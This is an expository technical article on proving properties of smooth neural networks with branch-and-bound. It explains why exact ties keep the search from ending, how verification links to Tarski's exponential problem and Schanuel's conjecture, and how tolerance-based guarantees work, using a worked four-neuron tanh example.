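# Tolerance, termination and cost when branch-and-bound verifies smooth neural networks

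## Proving a property of a smooth network by splitting its domain

Neural network verification means proving by calculation that a network meets a stated requirement on every input in some region, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. The stakes are highest where a network steers a physical system. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots as examples. Since 2020 researchers have run a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, in which each tool receives a network, a requirement and a time limit. A tool scores 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated", nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

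The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, and most of its rivals rely on branch-and-bound, which cuts a problem into smaller cases, computes a guaranteed bound on each, and drops every case that the bound settles. The method is called spatial branch-and-bound when the cases are regions of a continuous space. *A Decomposition-Based Data-Driven Branch-and-Bound Approach for Black-Box Global Optimization* (2026) describes it as a recursive subdivision of the domain, with a valid lower bound on each piece, that ends once the best upper and lower bounds differ by less than a chosen tolerance. This tolerance is a convenience for many networks, but when the activation functions are curved, the search sometimes cannot end without it.

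### Networks, properties and margins

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, the bias, to get its pre-activation. It then applies a fixed function, the activation function. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) writes layer k as n̂ₖ = Wₖnₖ₋₁ + bₖ and nₖ = f(n̂ₖ), where n̂ₖ holds the pre-activations. The last layer usually has no activation function. Every step except f is linear, so the difficulty of verification comes from f.

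Verification research has studied the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, more than any other activation. ReLU returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so its graph consists of two straight pieces. The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises in an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ), rises the same way from −1 to 1. A smooth network uses activations that, like these two, are curved everywhere. Such activations are not limited to older designs. Kern and colleagues point out that the language models GPT and BERT use a curved activation named GELU, and that the LLaMA models use variants of another, Swish.

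To verify a requirement on a network f, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, define h(x) = s(f(x)), where s scores the network's output, and ask whether h(x) > 0 for every x in a bounded region. For an image classifier, h might be the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong classes, and the region might be all images whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most some small amount. That region is a box, meaning a product of intervals, one for each pixel.

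More complicated requirements can be written in the same form. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) turn "c·y > b", for a network output y, into an extra output neuron that computes c·y − b. With several inequalities, h is the smallest of these differences if all must hold, or the largest if one is enough. Verifying the property then only requires finding the sign of the minimum of h over the box.

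That minimum is the margin, m. Bunel and colleagues use the word only for a positive minimum, the amount by which a true property holds, but here m can take either sign. A positive m means that the network is safe on the domain, and a negative m means that some input violates the property. Conventions differ on an exact tie, m = 0. Under the strict requirement h(x) > 0, one input with h(x) = 0 violates the property, but Kern and colleagues phrase their properties with "at most" and count the equivalent case as safe. An exact tie would be very unlikely for a network trained on real data, but it matters here as the limit of near-ties, which do occur.

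### The search loop

Branch-and-bound decides the sign of the minimum without first having to find the minimum. In its simplest form it runs as follows.

1. Start a list of open boxes containing one entry, the whole domain.
2. If the list is empty, stop: the property holds. Otherwise take a box B from the list.
3. Compute a number L(B) that is certain to be no larger than h(x) for any x in B. If L(B) > 0, close the box and return to step 2.
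4. Evaluate h at some point of B, for example the midpoint. If the value is 0 or less, stop: the property fails, and the point is a counterexample.
5. Cut B into two smaller boxes, put both on the list and return to step 2.

A single bad input refutes the property, but a proof requires closing every box with a positive lower bound on h. The closed boxes together cover the domain, so h is positive everywhere. Loose bounds don't invalidate the proof, but they slow it down, because boxes that a tighter bound would have closed have to be split again.

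Bunel and colleagues instead write the loop as a search for the minimum of h. They keep a global upper bound, the lowest value of h found so far, and a global lower bound, the lowest L(B) among the open boxes, and stop when the two differ by less than a small ε. For the yes-or-no version, they start the upper bound at 0 so that they can immediately discard any box with a positive lower bound.

Step 5 can cut either the input domain or the range of a single neuron's pre-activation. Cutting the input domain is simpler, and the basic rule of Bunel and colleagues halves the longest edge of the box. This works when the network has few inputs. An image has thousands, and halving one pixel's range barely changes anything, so verifiers for large networks tend to cut a pre-activation range instead. A box is then a set of pre-activation ranges. Shi and colleagues cut pre-activation ranges for arbitrary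 curved functions. Their search keeps a pool of boxes, takes some out, picks a neuron and a cutting point for each, and discards every new box whose bound is positive.

### ReLU networks run out of cuts

The obvious place to split a ReLU neuron's pre-activation range is 0. The neuron is then linear on each side, outputting 0 when its input is negative and the input itself when it is positive, so it no longer needs to be approximated.

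A toy network from Bunel and colleagues shows how splitting can tighten a bound. It takes two inputs between −2 and 2, feeds x₁ + x₂ to one ReLU and −x₁ − x₂ to another, and outputs minus the sum of the two. The property to prove is that the output stays above −5. Each neuron can reach 4, so a bound that treats them separately gives −8, which is too loose to prove the property. Suppose we split the domain where the first neuron's input is 0. On the side where x₁ + x₂ is positive, the second neuron outputs 0, so the network's output is −(x₁ + x₂), with a minimum of −4. By symmetry, the minimum on the other side is also −4. The network is linear on each side, so these minima are exact, and the property holds with a margin of 1.

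The same happens in any ReLU network if the search goes on long enough. With N neurons there are at most 2ᴺ combinations of sides. In the worst case, as Bunel and colleagues note of an earlier ReLU verifier, the search works through all of them, and every remaining problem is a linear program. The number of combinations can be enormous, but it is finite. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) states a general theorem that branch-and-bound ends in finite time if the partitioning is a finite process.

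Bunel and colleagues explicitly leave sigmoid and tanh out of their framework because neither function is linear on any interval. The second derivative of the sigmoid is σ(x)(1 − σ(x))(1 − 2σ(x)) (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021, *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*), which is positive for negative x, negative for positive x, and zero only at x = 0. The sigmoid is therefore convex to the left of 0 and concave to the right. Tanh has the same shape because it is a stretched and shifted sigmoid.

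Splitting the domain of tanh shrinks the error of a straight-line approximation but never removes it. The line joining the ends of the tanh curve over [1, 1.5] lies 0.015 below the curve at its midpoint. The gap is 0.004 over [1, 1.25] and 0.001 over [1, 1.125]. Splitting a ReLU network must end because it has finitely many combinations of linear pieces, but this argument does not apply to smooth networks. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) knew of no algorithm certain to end with a correct answer on every smooth network, and they tied the question of whether one can exist to an open problem in logic.

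In practice, splitting still helps a great deal on smooth networks. Shi and colleagues compared their search with the same bounding method run without any splitting of curved activations. They used image-classification problems, leaving out easy cases and those where an attack had already found a counterexample. On networks with four layers of 100 neurons, splitting raised the number of proofs out of 100 from 25 to 49 for tanh, from 28 to 58 for sigmoid, and from 4 to 60 for sine. They also ran 23 problems from electric power planning, in which the network proposes an operating plan for power plants and h encodes physical constraints on it. An attack refuted one, and splitting proved the other 22, compared with 16 without it. All these runs had time limits, so a search that ran out of time may have been minutes from an answer or may never have finished.

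### A network with four neurons

A very small network is enough to produce both kinds of problem. It has one input x and one hidden layer of four tanh neurons:

g(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − tanh(2x + 1) + tanh(2x − 1), for x in [−1, 2].

The pre-activations are x + 1, x − 1, 2x + 1 and 2x − 1, and the output weights are 1, −1, −1 and 1. The network is invented, and its figures are original calculations from the formula, rounded to three decimals.

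Its minimum can be found without any search. Let ψ(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1). Replacing x by 2x gives ψ(2x) = tanh(2x + 1) − tanh(2x − 1), and therefore

g(x) = ψ(x) − ψ(2x).

The function ψ is a single bump centred on 0, with ψ(−x) = ψ(x). Its slope is the slope of tanh at x + 1 minus the slope of tanh at x − 1, and tanh gets flatter further from 0. For positive x, the point x + 1 is further from 0 than x − 1, so the slope of ψ is negative. By symmetry, ψ decreases as |x| grows. For any x other than 0, the point 2x is further from 0 than x, so ψ(2x) is smaller than ψ(x) and g(x) is positive. At x = 0 the two terms are equal, so g(0) = 0.

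So g has its minimum, exactly 0, at a single known input. Adding a constant now gives a property with any margin one likes:

h(x) = g(x) + m.

With m = 0.1, h is at least 0.1 everywhere, so the network is safe. With m = −0.1, the network is unsafe, and the violations cover the interval from about −0.23 to 0.23. With m = 0, there is an exact tie at x = 0. Because m is the bias of the output neuron, all three are ordinary tanh networks that differ only in that number.

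Replacing tanh with ReLU in the same four neurons gives a function with corners at −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. Cutting the domain at the three corners inside it leaves four straight pieces, and the values at their ends give the exact minimum, −0.5 at x = 0.5. The tanh function has no corners, so it can't be split into straight pieces this way.

### Two rounds by hand

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to get the bounds in step 3. It takes the range of x, computes the range of each pre-activation, and applies the activation function to the two endpoints. This works for any increasing activation, as *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) notes, because the smallest input gives the smallest output and the largest input gives the largest. Real verifiers mostly use tighter bounds, but Agate, a newcomer to VNN-COMP 2026, combined basic interval bounds with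 splitting of the input domain, which is the scheme used below. It finished last, which its developer attributes partly to a bug in how it reported counterexamples.

On the whole domain [−1, 2] the four pre-activations range over [0, 3], [−2, 1], [−1, 5] and [−3, 3]. To get the lowest conceivable output, take the bottom of the range for the two neurons with weight 1 and the top for the two with weight −1:

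tanh(0) − tanh(1) − tanh(5) + tanh(−3) = 0 − 0.762 − 1.000 − 0.995 = −2.757.

The true minimum is 0, so the bound is very loose. It uses x = −1 for the first and fourth neurons and x = 2 for the second and third, but the network receives only one x at a time. At the midpoint x = 0.5, g = 0.403, which is not a counterexample, so the search splits the interval there and then splits both halves again.

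| Box | Lower bound on g | True minimum of g | g at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 2] | −2.757 | 0 | 0.403 |
| [−1, 0.5] | −1.497 | 0 | 0.116 |
| [0.5, 2] | −0.856 | 0.229 | 0.640 |
| [−1, −0.25] | −0.609 | 0.116 | 0.551 |
| [−0.25, 0.5] | −0.772 | 0 | 0.030 |
| [0.5, 1.25] | −0.338 | 0.403 | 0.722 |
| [1.25, 2] | 0.122 | 0.229 | 0.413 |

Adding m to every entry gives the bounds for h. After the second round, the box [1.25, 2] has a positive bound for all three choices of m, so the search closes it. The other three boxes stay open. On two of them g is well above zero, and they stay open only because interval arithmetic gives loose bounds, which smaller boxes will fix. The third, [−0.25, 0.5], contains the minimum, and the outcome there depends on m.

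For m = −0.1, the search is already over because the midpoint of that box, 0.125, is a counterexample, with h = 0.030 − 0.1 = −0.070. The search found it early because the violations cover a wide range of inputs. With m = −0.0001, they would all lie within about 0.007 of 0, and the search would need many more cuts to find one.

For m = 0.1 the bound on the box is −0.672, so the search must continue. Further bisection eventually closes every box, but this needs a proof about how the bounds and the cuts behave together. With any margin m above 0.772, all four boxes would already have closed.

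For m = 0 the search never ends. One of the boxes always contains 0, and the true minimum on that box is 0, so no valid lower bound there can be positive. The box therefore stays open, whatever method computes the bound. Accepting a bound of exactly 0 would not help interval arithmetic. On any box with 0 in its interior, it bounds each of the four terms strictly below the term's value at x = 0, so the total is strictly below g(0) = 0.

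The search could still stop by refuting the property, if it tested x = 0 and found that h is not above 0 there. This can't happen on the domain [−1, 2], because repeated halving cuts it only at points of the form −1 + 3k/2ʲ, where k and j are whole numbers. Such a point equals 0 only if 3k = 2ʲ, which is impossible because no power of 2 is a multiple of 3. The midpoints that the search tests are these same points, so it gets arbitrarily close to 0 and always finds g positive. On the symmetric domain [−1, 1], the first midpoint would have been 0, and the search would have refuted the property in one step.

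## Whether an exact verdict can be had at all

The search on the four-neuron network ran forever at m = 0, but another algorithm might settle that case and every other one. A problem is decidable if a single algorithm answers every instance of it correctly after finitely many steps. The term applies to a whole family of questions. Any one network either satisfies its requirement or doesn't, so a program that prints the right verdict for it trivially exists, even if nobody knows which program it is.

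For neural networks, an instance of the verification problem is a network with rational weights and biases, together with a condition on its inputs and outputs. Isac and colleagues ask whether some input meets the condition. The condition usually describes a violation, so "no" means the network is safe. They call a verifier sound if its answers are always correct, and complete if it always finishes. The problem is decidable only if some verifier is both sound and complete.

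### ReLU networks: decidable, with a high worst-case cost

For ReLU networks, searching all combinations of linear pieces gives a sound and complete verifier, so the problem is decidable. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) proves that it is also NP-complete. A violating input can be checked quickly, but a fast general method for finding one would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems that no one has learned to solve quickly in decades of work.

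The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "A or B or C", and a solution is a choice of values that satisfies every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a ReLU neuron can check a clause by computing 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if all three variables are 0 and 1 otherwise. The network's inputs are real numbers, so the verification query restricts each input r to 0 or 1 by requiring ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5 to equal zero. It also requires every clause to output 1. An input that meets these requirements exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

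Simplifying the network doesn't make the problem much easier. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that it stays NP-hard when the weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove the same for networks with at most four neurons per layer. They also study a ReLU network that takes its own output as its next input, as when a controller acts repeatedly. If the number of steps has no limit, the problem becomes undecidable, because such a network can simulate any computer program. For a single pass through a ReLU network, though, an algorithm can always reach an exact verdict given enough time.

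### Sigmoid, tanh and Tarski's exponential problem

For curved activations, the question leads to a problem that the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. He had found an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison and the logical phrases "and", "not", "for every" and "there exists". He asked whether such an algorithm exists when the statements may also contain the exponential function eˣ. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* still lists the answer as unknown in 2026.

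Isac and colleagues proved that a form of neural network verification is decidable if and only if the theory of the real numbers with exp is decidable. The networks may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common activation, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

One half of the proof rewrites a network query as a statement about exp. Their example is a network with three inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

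y = 4σ(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₃)).

The query asks whether y can lie between 1 and 2. Let b be the pre-activation of the sigmoid neuron and f its output. The only part of the query that goes beyond Tarski's original language is f = σ(b). Since σ(b) = eᵇ/(eᵇ + 1), that condition is the same as

(eᵇ + 1)·f = eᵇ,

which uses only multiplication, addition and exp. An algorithm for Tarski's problem could therefore answer the query. (The answer is yes, since setting all inputs to 0 gives y = 2.) The replacement for tanh is (eᵇ + e⁻ᵇ)·f = eᵇ − e⁻ᵇ. These replacements work for a network of any depth.

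The other half shows that a sound and complete verifier would solve Tarski's problem. This is harder, because a network multiplies numbers only by fixed weights, whereas Tarski's statements can multiply two unknowns. The proof relies on the fact that a query can fix a neuron's output and leave its input unknown, which amounts to running the activation function backwards. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1. A sigmoid neuron with output x has the input ln x − ln(1 − x), and a tanh neuron with output x has the input ½(ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)). An NLReLU neuron run forwards on x gives ln(1 + x). Combining them gives

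σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

At x = 0.5 the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which sum to −0.693, or ln 0.5. For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) equals ln x. A query that can express ln can also express exp, by swapping input and output, and the product of two positive numbers a and b, as exp(ln a + ln b). Products with zero or negative factors need only a few extra cases.

We can now translate the statement "eᵃ⁺ᵇ = eᵃ·eᵇ has a solution" by writing it as four conditions, p = eᵃ, q = eᵇ, r = eᵃ⁺ᵇ and r = p·q, and replacing each with conditions on neurons.

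This still leaves a gap, because a network query only asks whether suitable values exist, while Tarski's problem also includes statements such as "for every x there is a y such that, for every z, ...". Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that the theory with exp is model-complete, meaning that every formula in it has an equivalent one that only asserts the existence of some values. This theorem alone doesn't close the gap, because a verifier needs the equivalent formula as its query, and Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm that finds it. They therefore use exp(1/(1 + x²)) in place of exp. Angus Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that an algorithm can do the conversion for this function, and that deciding its theory is enough to decide the theory with the full exponential. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* doesn't need this substitution because it allows "for every" and "there exists"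 in any order in the questions about networks, so its version of the equivalence concerns a broader class of questions than verifiers receive.

A positive answer to Tarski's problem would make verification decidable for ordinary sigmoid and tanh networks, but the theorem does not show that a negative answer would make it undecidable, because the translation from exp back to networks needs NLReLU. Isac and colleagues left a version without NLReLU for future work. The translated queries also let their unknowns range over all real numbers, whereas a verifier normally works on a box.

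The same open problem arises in training. Hankala, Hannula and colleagues (2023) showed in *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* that the training problem for sigmoid networks is equivalent to deciding existential statements about exp.

### What Schanuel's conjecture would settle

Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the theory of the real numbers with exp is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) used this result to show that, under the same conjecture, verifying sigmoid networks with rational parameters is decidable at any depth.

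Schanuel's conjecture, from number theory, is about which polynomial equations can hold between numbers and their exponentials. Roughly, it says that such equations hold only when the laws of algebra and the rule eᵃ⁺ᵇ = eᵃ·eᵇ force them to. Mathematicians have proved very little of it. For example, nobody has shown that eᵉ is irrational, though the conjecture implies it.

Schanuel's conjecture matters for decidability because deciding a statement about exp can come down to whether some expression in exponentials is exactly 0. Computing enough digits will eventually reveal a nonzero value, but no finite number of digits can prove that the value is exactly 0. If the conjecture holds, every exact zero has an algebraic reason that an algorithm can search for.

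Even then, an exact procedure might be impractical. Bournez and colleagues collect results by Wurm on exact verification for several activations, including ELU, arctan and the Gaussian. When networks with these activations may also contain neurons that pass their input on unchanged, exact verification is at least as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Researchers generally believe that problem is harder than the NP-complete ones. Bournez and colleagues do not list sigmoid or tanh for this result.

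### One hidden layer

Ivanov and colleagues also have a result that doesn't depend on any conjecture. It concerns sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer and an interval for each input, and the same idea works for tanh. The running example shows how it goes. Put t = e²ˣ. Then

tanh(x + 1) = (e²t − 1)/(e²t + 1) and tanh(2x + 1) = (e²t² − 1)/(e²t² + 1),

and the other two neurons take similar forms. The domain −1 ≤ x ≤ 2 becomes e⁻² ≤ t ≤ e⁴. The unknown no longer appears in an exponent, and all that remains of the exponential function is a few constants such as e². If those constants were rational, Tarski's original algorithm would apply.

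The theorem of Ivanov and colleagues assumes that eᵇ is rational for every bias b, and that e^(a/d) is rational for every interval endpoint a, where d is the product of the denominators of the first-layer weights. They call this assumption mild because arbitrarily small changes to the parameters can satisfy it. But e raised to a nonzero rational power is never rational, so a network with nonzero rational biases never meets the assumption without such changes. Even a small change can turn a tie into a violation, which matters when the question is exact. Isac and colleagues cite the result without mentioning the assumption.

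A short argument that goes beyond the *Verisig* paper removes the assumption when the biases and endpoints are rational. All the constants are then integer powers of a single number c = e^(1/D), where D is a common denominator. Tarski's method reduces the question to finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities in c with integer coefficients. Charles Hermite proved in 1873 that e is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients, and it follows that c isn't either. Computing c to enough digits therefore gives the sign of every polynomial that isn't zero everywhere, so the method reaches a verdict in finite time.

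Verification of networks with one hidden layer on a rational box is therefore decidable, including the four-neuron network for every rational m. The substitution fails for deeper networks because the second layer applies an exponential to a fraction in t, and no change of variable removes both exponentials.

### What the sine result does and doesn't imply

Some networks use sine as their activation. Real arithmetic with sine is undecidable, even for formulas with one variable, as Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti (2026) recall in *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics*.

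With several variables, no algorithm can decide every formula that contains sine, because such formulas can express that a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. The conditions sin(p) = 0 and 3 < p < 4 force p to be π, and then sin(n·p) = 0 holds exactly when n is a whole number. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has such a solution.

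The construction does not show that verifying sine networks is undecidable. The formula multiplies two unknowns, n and p, while a network multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights. More importantly, n has to range over all whole numbers. On a bounded box, the pre-activation of every sine neuron stays within a bounded range, where sine has finitely many zeros. With an input between −1 and 1 and a weight of 30, for instance, it has 19 zeros. The construction therefore doesn't apply to the kind of problem that Shi and colleagues solved for sine networks, whose inputs lie in a small box.

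The theorem also doesn't show that the bounded problem is decidable. Recognising an exact zero is difficult for sine too, and Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) point out in *δ-Decidability over the Reals* that bounding the variables isn't enough to make exact decisions possible for computable functions in general. Hankala and colleagues show that training is undecidable for sinusoidal activations, but the unknowns in that problem are the weights, whose size is unbounded.

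### Two different obstacles at an exact tie

The failure of branch-and-bound on ties is a different problem from the lack of a known decision procedure, though discussions of smooth networks often confuse the two. The running example at m = 0 shows the difference. It belongs to a class that the argument above shows to be decidable, and its verdict is already known because the slope of ψ showed that g is zero at x = 0 and positive everywhere else.

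Pure algebra, which a program can carry out, leads to the same verdict. Write q for e² and s for t + 1/t, where t = e²ˣ as before. The first two neurons then combine into

ψ(x) = 2(q² − 1)/(qs + q² + 1).

Replacing x by 2x turns t into t², and therefore s into t² + 1/t² = s² − 2. The numerators are equal and positive, so g(x) ≥ 0 exactly when s² − 2 ≥ s, or equivalently (s − 2)(s + 1) ≥ 0. This always holds because t + 1/t is at least 2 for positive t. The requirement g(x) ≥ 0 is therefore true for every x, but g(x) > 0 fails at x = 0, where s = 2.

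Interval splitting can't prove even the weaker requirement. On a small box of width w that has 0 in its interior, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on g of about −1.26w, so halving the width halves the shortfall but never removes it. The algebra succeeds because it cancels terms exactly, which interval arithmetic can't do.

Neither obstacle implies the other. Branch-and-bound with these bounds would still run forever on this network if someone solved Tarski's problem by finding a decision algorithm, and it would still settle the network at m = 0.1 if someone proved the theory with exp undecidable.

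Given suitable bounds and cuts, splitting a box settles every problem whose margin isn't zero. Combining this with an algorithm that could always recognise a tie, where the margin is exactly zero, would decide every problem. For smooth networks on a box, the open logical question is therefore whether such an algorithm exists.

Knowing where the tie is doesn't solve this. At x = 0 the four terms of g are tanh(1), −tanh(−1), −tanh(1) and tanh(−1), and a person sees at once that they cancel. A program that computes each term to fifty digits with a guaranteed error bound can show only that the sum lies within about 10⁻⁵⁰ of zero. Gallego-Hernández and colleagues note that no general algorithm can even check whether a proposed solution satisfies a formula with functions of this kind.

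### Problems whose answer survives a small change

Since exact ties cause the trouble, one can ask for an algorithm that is guaranteed to finish in every other case. Stefan Ratschan began this line of work by studying when the truth of a formula is stable under perturbations, meaning that slightly changing the functions in it does not change the answer. With m = 0.1, the running example is stable because adding any error smaller than 0.1 to h leaves it positive everywhere. With m = −0.1 it is also stable, since a small error can't remove the violation at x = 0. With m = 0 it is unstable, because raising h by any amount removes the only violation.

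Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski later proved that systems of equations between real-analytic functions on a closed, bounded domain are quasi-decidable. This means that some algorithm always answers correctly and finishes on every problem with a stable answer, but may run forever on the others. Analytic functions, which a power series represents near every point, include sigmoid, tanh, GELU and sine. The theorem also covers a violation h(x) ≤ 0, which can be written as the equation h(x) + z = 0, where z is a new unknown between 0 and some large number.

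This guarantee is weaker than decidability, but it covers nearly every problem that a user of a verifier would meet. However, the user can't always tell in advance whether a problem is stable. Gao and colleagues prove that an algorithm can test for their version of stability in a decidable theory but not in an undecidable one. Their procedure always finishes on bounded problems because it allows a small tolerance and gives a weaker answer in doubtful cases.

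Leaving out near-ties also brings the complexity down to that of ReLU networks. Bournez and colleagues define a robust version of verification with a number δ > 0. The correct answer is "yes" if some input brings the output within δ of the forbidden region, and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away from it. They prove that this problem is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid, GELU and other common activations, even with only six neurons per layer. It is in NP because evaluating the network at a suitable input to a precision of δ/4 is enough to tell the two cases apart. It is NP-hard because verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, and a smooth network can approximate a ReLU network to within δ/4 using two extra neurons per layer. If the closest output lies between δ and 2δ from the forbidden region, neither case applies and the algorithm may return either answer.

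## What the tolerance applies to

A verifier that is allowed some tolerance on near-ties can always finish, but the effect of a tolerance of 0.01 depends on which quantity it loosens. Depending on the method, it may apply to the gap between two bounds on a minimum, to a difference between class scores, or to every equation in a formula. These readings are close to one another on the four-neuron network but can differ by a factor of millions on a deep network.

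### A gap between two bounds

When the search of Bunel and colleagues stops because its global bounds on the minimum m of h are close enough, the result is ε-optimal, meaning that U − L ≤ ε, where L is the lower bound and U is the lowest value of h found so far. This stopping rule does not involve the requirement h(x) > 0, so the verdict depends on where 0 lies relative to these bounds. If L > 0, the network is safe. If U ≤ 0, the input that gave U violates the property. If L ≤ 0 < U, that input is a near-violation, where h is positive but at most ε.

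In the running example with m = 0 and ε = 0.01, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound L of about −1.26 times the width on a small box around 0. After nine rounds of halving, the width is 0.0059 and L is about −0.0074. The midpoint of the box that contains 0 is about −0.001, where h is 0.000002. The gap between h there and L is below 0.01, so the search that used to run forever stops and reports a near-violation.

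With m = 0.005 the network is safe, but the same nine rounds give L ≈ −0.0024 and U ≈ 0.005, and the search again stops with a near-violation. One more round would have raised every lower bound above 0. The search can also miss a small violation when m lies between −ε and 0, because it may stop while U is still positive.

### A weakened formula

Logic-based verifiers give a solver a formula that describes a violation, such as "there is an x in [−1, 2] with h(x) ≤ 0". The solver returns "sat" if some values satisfy the formula and "unsat" if none do, so "unsat" proves the network safe. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) defined what a solver can guarantee when the formula contains functions such as exp and sine, in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*.

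Their definition first turns every inequality into an equation by adding an unknown, as before, so h(x) ≤ 0 becomes h(x) + v = 0 with v at least 0. Every formula then takes the form

there is an x in the box such that, for every i, at least one of the equations f_i1(x) = 0, f_i2(x) = 0, … holds.

For a positive rational number δ, the δ-weakening of the formula replaces each equation f_ij(x) = 0 with |f_ij(x)| ≤ δ. In the running example, this gives |h(x) + v| ≤ δ, and a suitable v exists exactly when h(x) ≤ δ.

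A δ-complete procedure always finishes and returns one of two answers:

- "unsat", meaning that the original formula has no solution;
- "δ-sat", meaning that the weakened formula has a solution.

Any solution of the original formula also solves the weakened one, so at least one answer is always correct. Both answers are correct when only the weakened formula has a solution, and the procedure may return either. In the running example, this happens when 0 < m ≤ δ. In their companion paper on δ-decidability, Gao and colleagues call this overlap the "grey area" and formulas outside it δ-robust. For a δ-robust formula, the two answers match the exact verdicts.

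### Counterexamples to within δ

*Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor et al., 2019) applied the idea to classifiers in a tool called Charon. Its function F is the h of an image classifier, a difference between class scores, on a region of inputs that should all get the same label. Charon uses gradients to search for an input x* that makes F small, and returns x* if it is a counterexample. Otherwise it tries to prove the property on the whole region, using a bounding method that a learned policy selects. If the proof fails, the policy splits the region in two and Charon repeats the process on each part.

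The basic algorithm accepts x* only if F(x*) ≤ 0, so it can run forever on a tie, as the simple search does. The paper therefore guarantees only that a returned input is "within δ of being a true counterexample". Such an input, called a δ-counterexample, lies in the region and satisfies F(x*) ≤ δ.

The tolerance δ applies to scores and does not bound the distance from x* to an input that the network misclassifies. In the running example with m = 0.005 and δ = 0.01, the input x = 0 is a δ-counterexample even though the network has no violation anywhere. Scores have no natural unit. Doubling every weight and bias in the last layer doubles F without changing any classification, so a δ of 0.01 for the doubled network is equivalent to a δ of 0.005 for the original.

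*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) defines a complete verifier as one that always verifies a property if it holds and otherwise returns a counterexample. Charon's guarantee is weaker, because it may return a δ-counterexample to a property that holds by less than δ. Anderson and colleagues tested Charon on ReLU networks, so their results don't show how often this happens on smooth networks.

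The table gives the answers that each definition allows on the running example when the tolerance is 0.01.

| Margin m | ε-optimal search | δ-complete solver | Charon's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | violation | δ-sat | input with h ≤ 0.01 |
| −0.005 | violation or near-violation | δ-sat | input with h ≤ 0.01 |
| 0 | near-violation, or the tie itself | δ-sat | input with h ≤ 0.01 |
| 0.005 | safe or near-violation | unsat or δ-sat | verified or input with h ≤ 0.01 |
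| 0.1 | safe | unsat | verified |

The definitions differ only on unsafe networks. When m = −0.1, an ε-optimal search must return a true violation, because U is within 0.01 of the minimum. The other two definitions also allow the search to return an input at which h is slightly positive, even though true violations exist nearby.

### Why a tolerance makes the problem decidable

Gao and colleagues argue that, with a tolerance, a finite grid of test points is enough to decide whether h(x) ≤ 0 on a box.

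1. Find a distance d such that h changes by less than δ/4 between any two inputs closer than d.
2. Choose finitely many grid points so that every input in the box lies within d of one of them.
3. Compute h at each grid point with an error below δ/8.
4. If some computed value is below δ/2, return "δ-sat". The true value there is below 5δ/8, so the input satisfies the weakened condition.
5. Otherwise return "unsat". The true value at every grid point is then at least 3δ/8. Any other input differs from a nearby grid point by less than δ/4, so h stays above δ/8 on the whole box.

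The general proof applies the same test to every equation in the formula. Step 1 is possible for any function that a program can compute to arbitrary precision on a closed, bounded domain. These functions include exp, sine, maxima, solutions of many differential equations, and all compositions of such functions, so they include ordinary neural networks.

In the running example, the slope of tanh is at most 1, so h changes by at most 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6 per unit of x. For δ = 0.01, grid points 0.0008 apart are close enough, which gives 3,751 points on [−1, 2]. At m = 0.1, every computed value is far above 0.005, so the answer is "unsat". At m = 0, the value at x = 0 is below 0.005, so the answer is "δ-sat". At m = 0.005, the lowest true value equals the threshold, so rounding errors in step 3 determine the answer, and either answer is correct.

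The argument proves that an algorithm exists, but that algorithm is impractical for a large network. With five inputs that each needed 3,751 grid values, it would evaluate the network about 7 × 10¹⁷ times. Practical solvers discard large boxes at once. Gao and colleagues show that one common method that does this, interval constraint propagation, is δ-complete provided that its pruning step meets certain conditions. Their companion paper shows that, even with the tolerance, the general problem is still undecidable without bounds on the variables.

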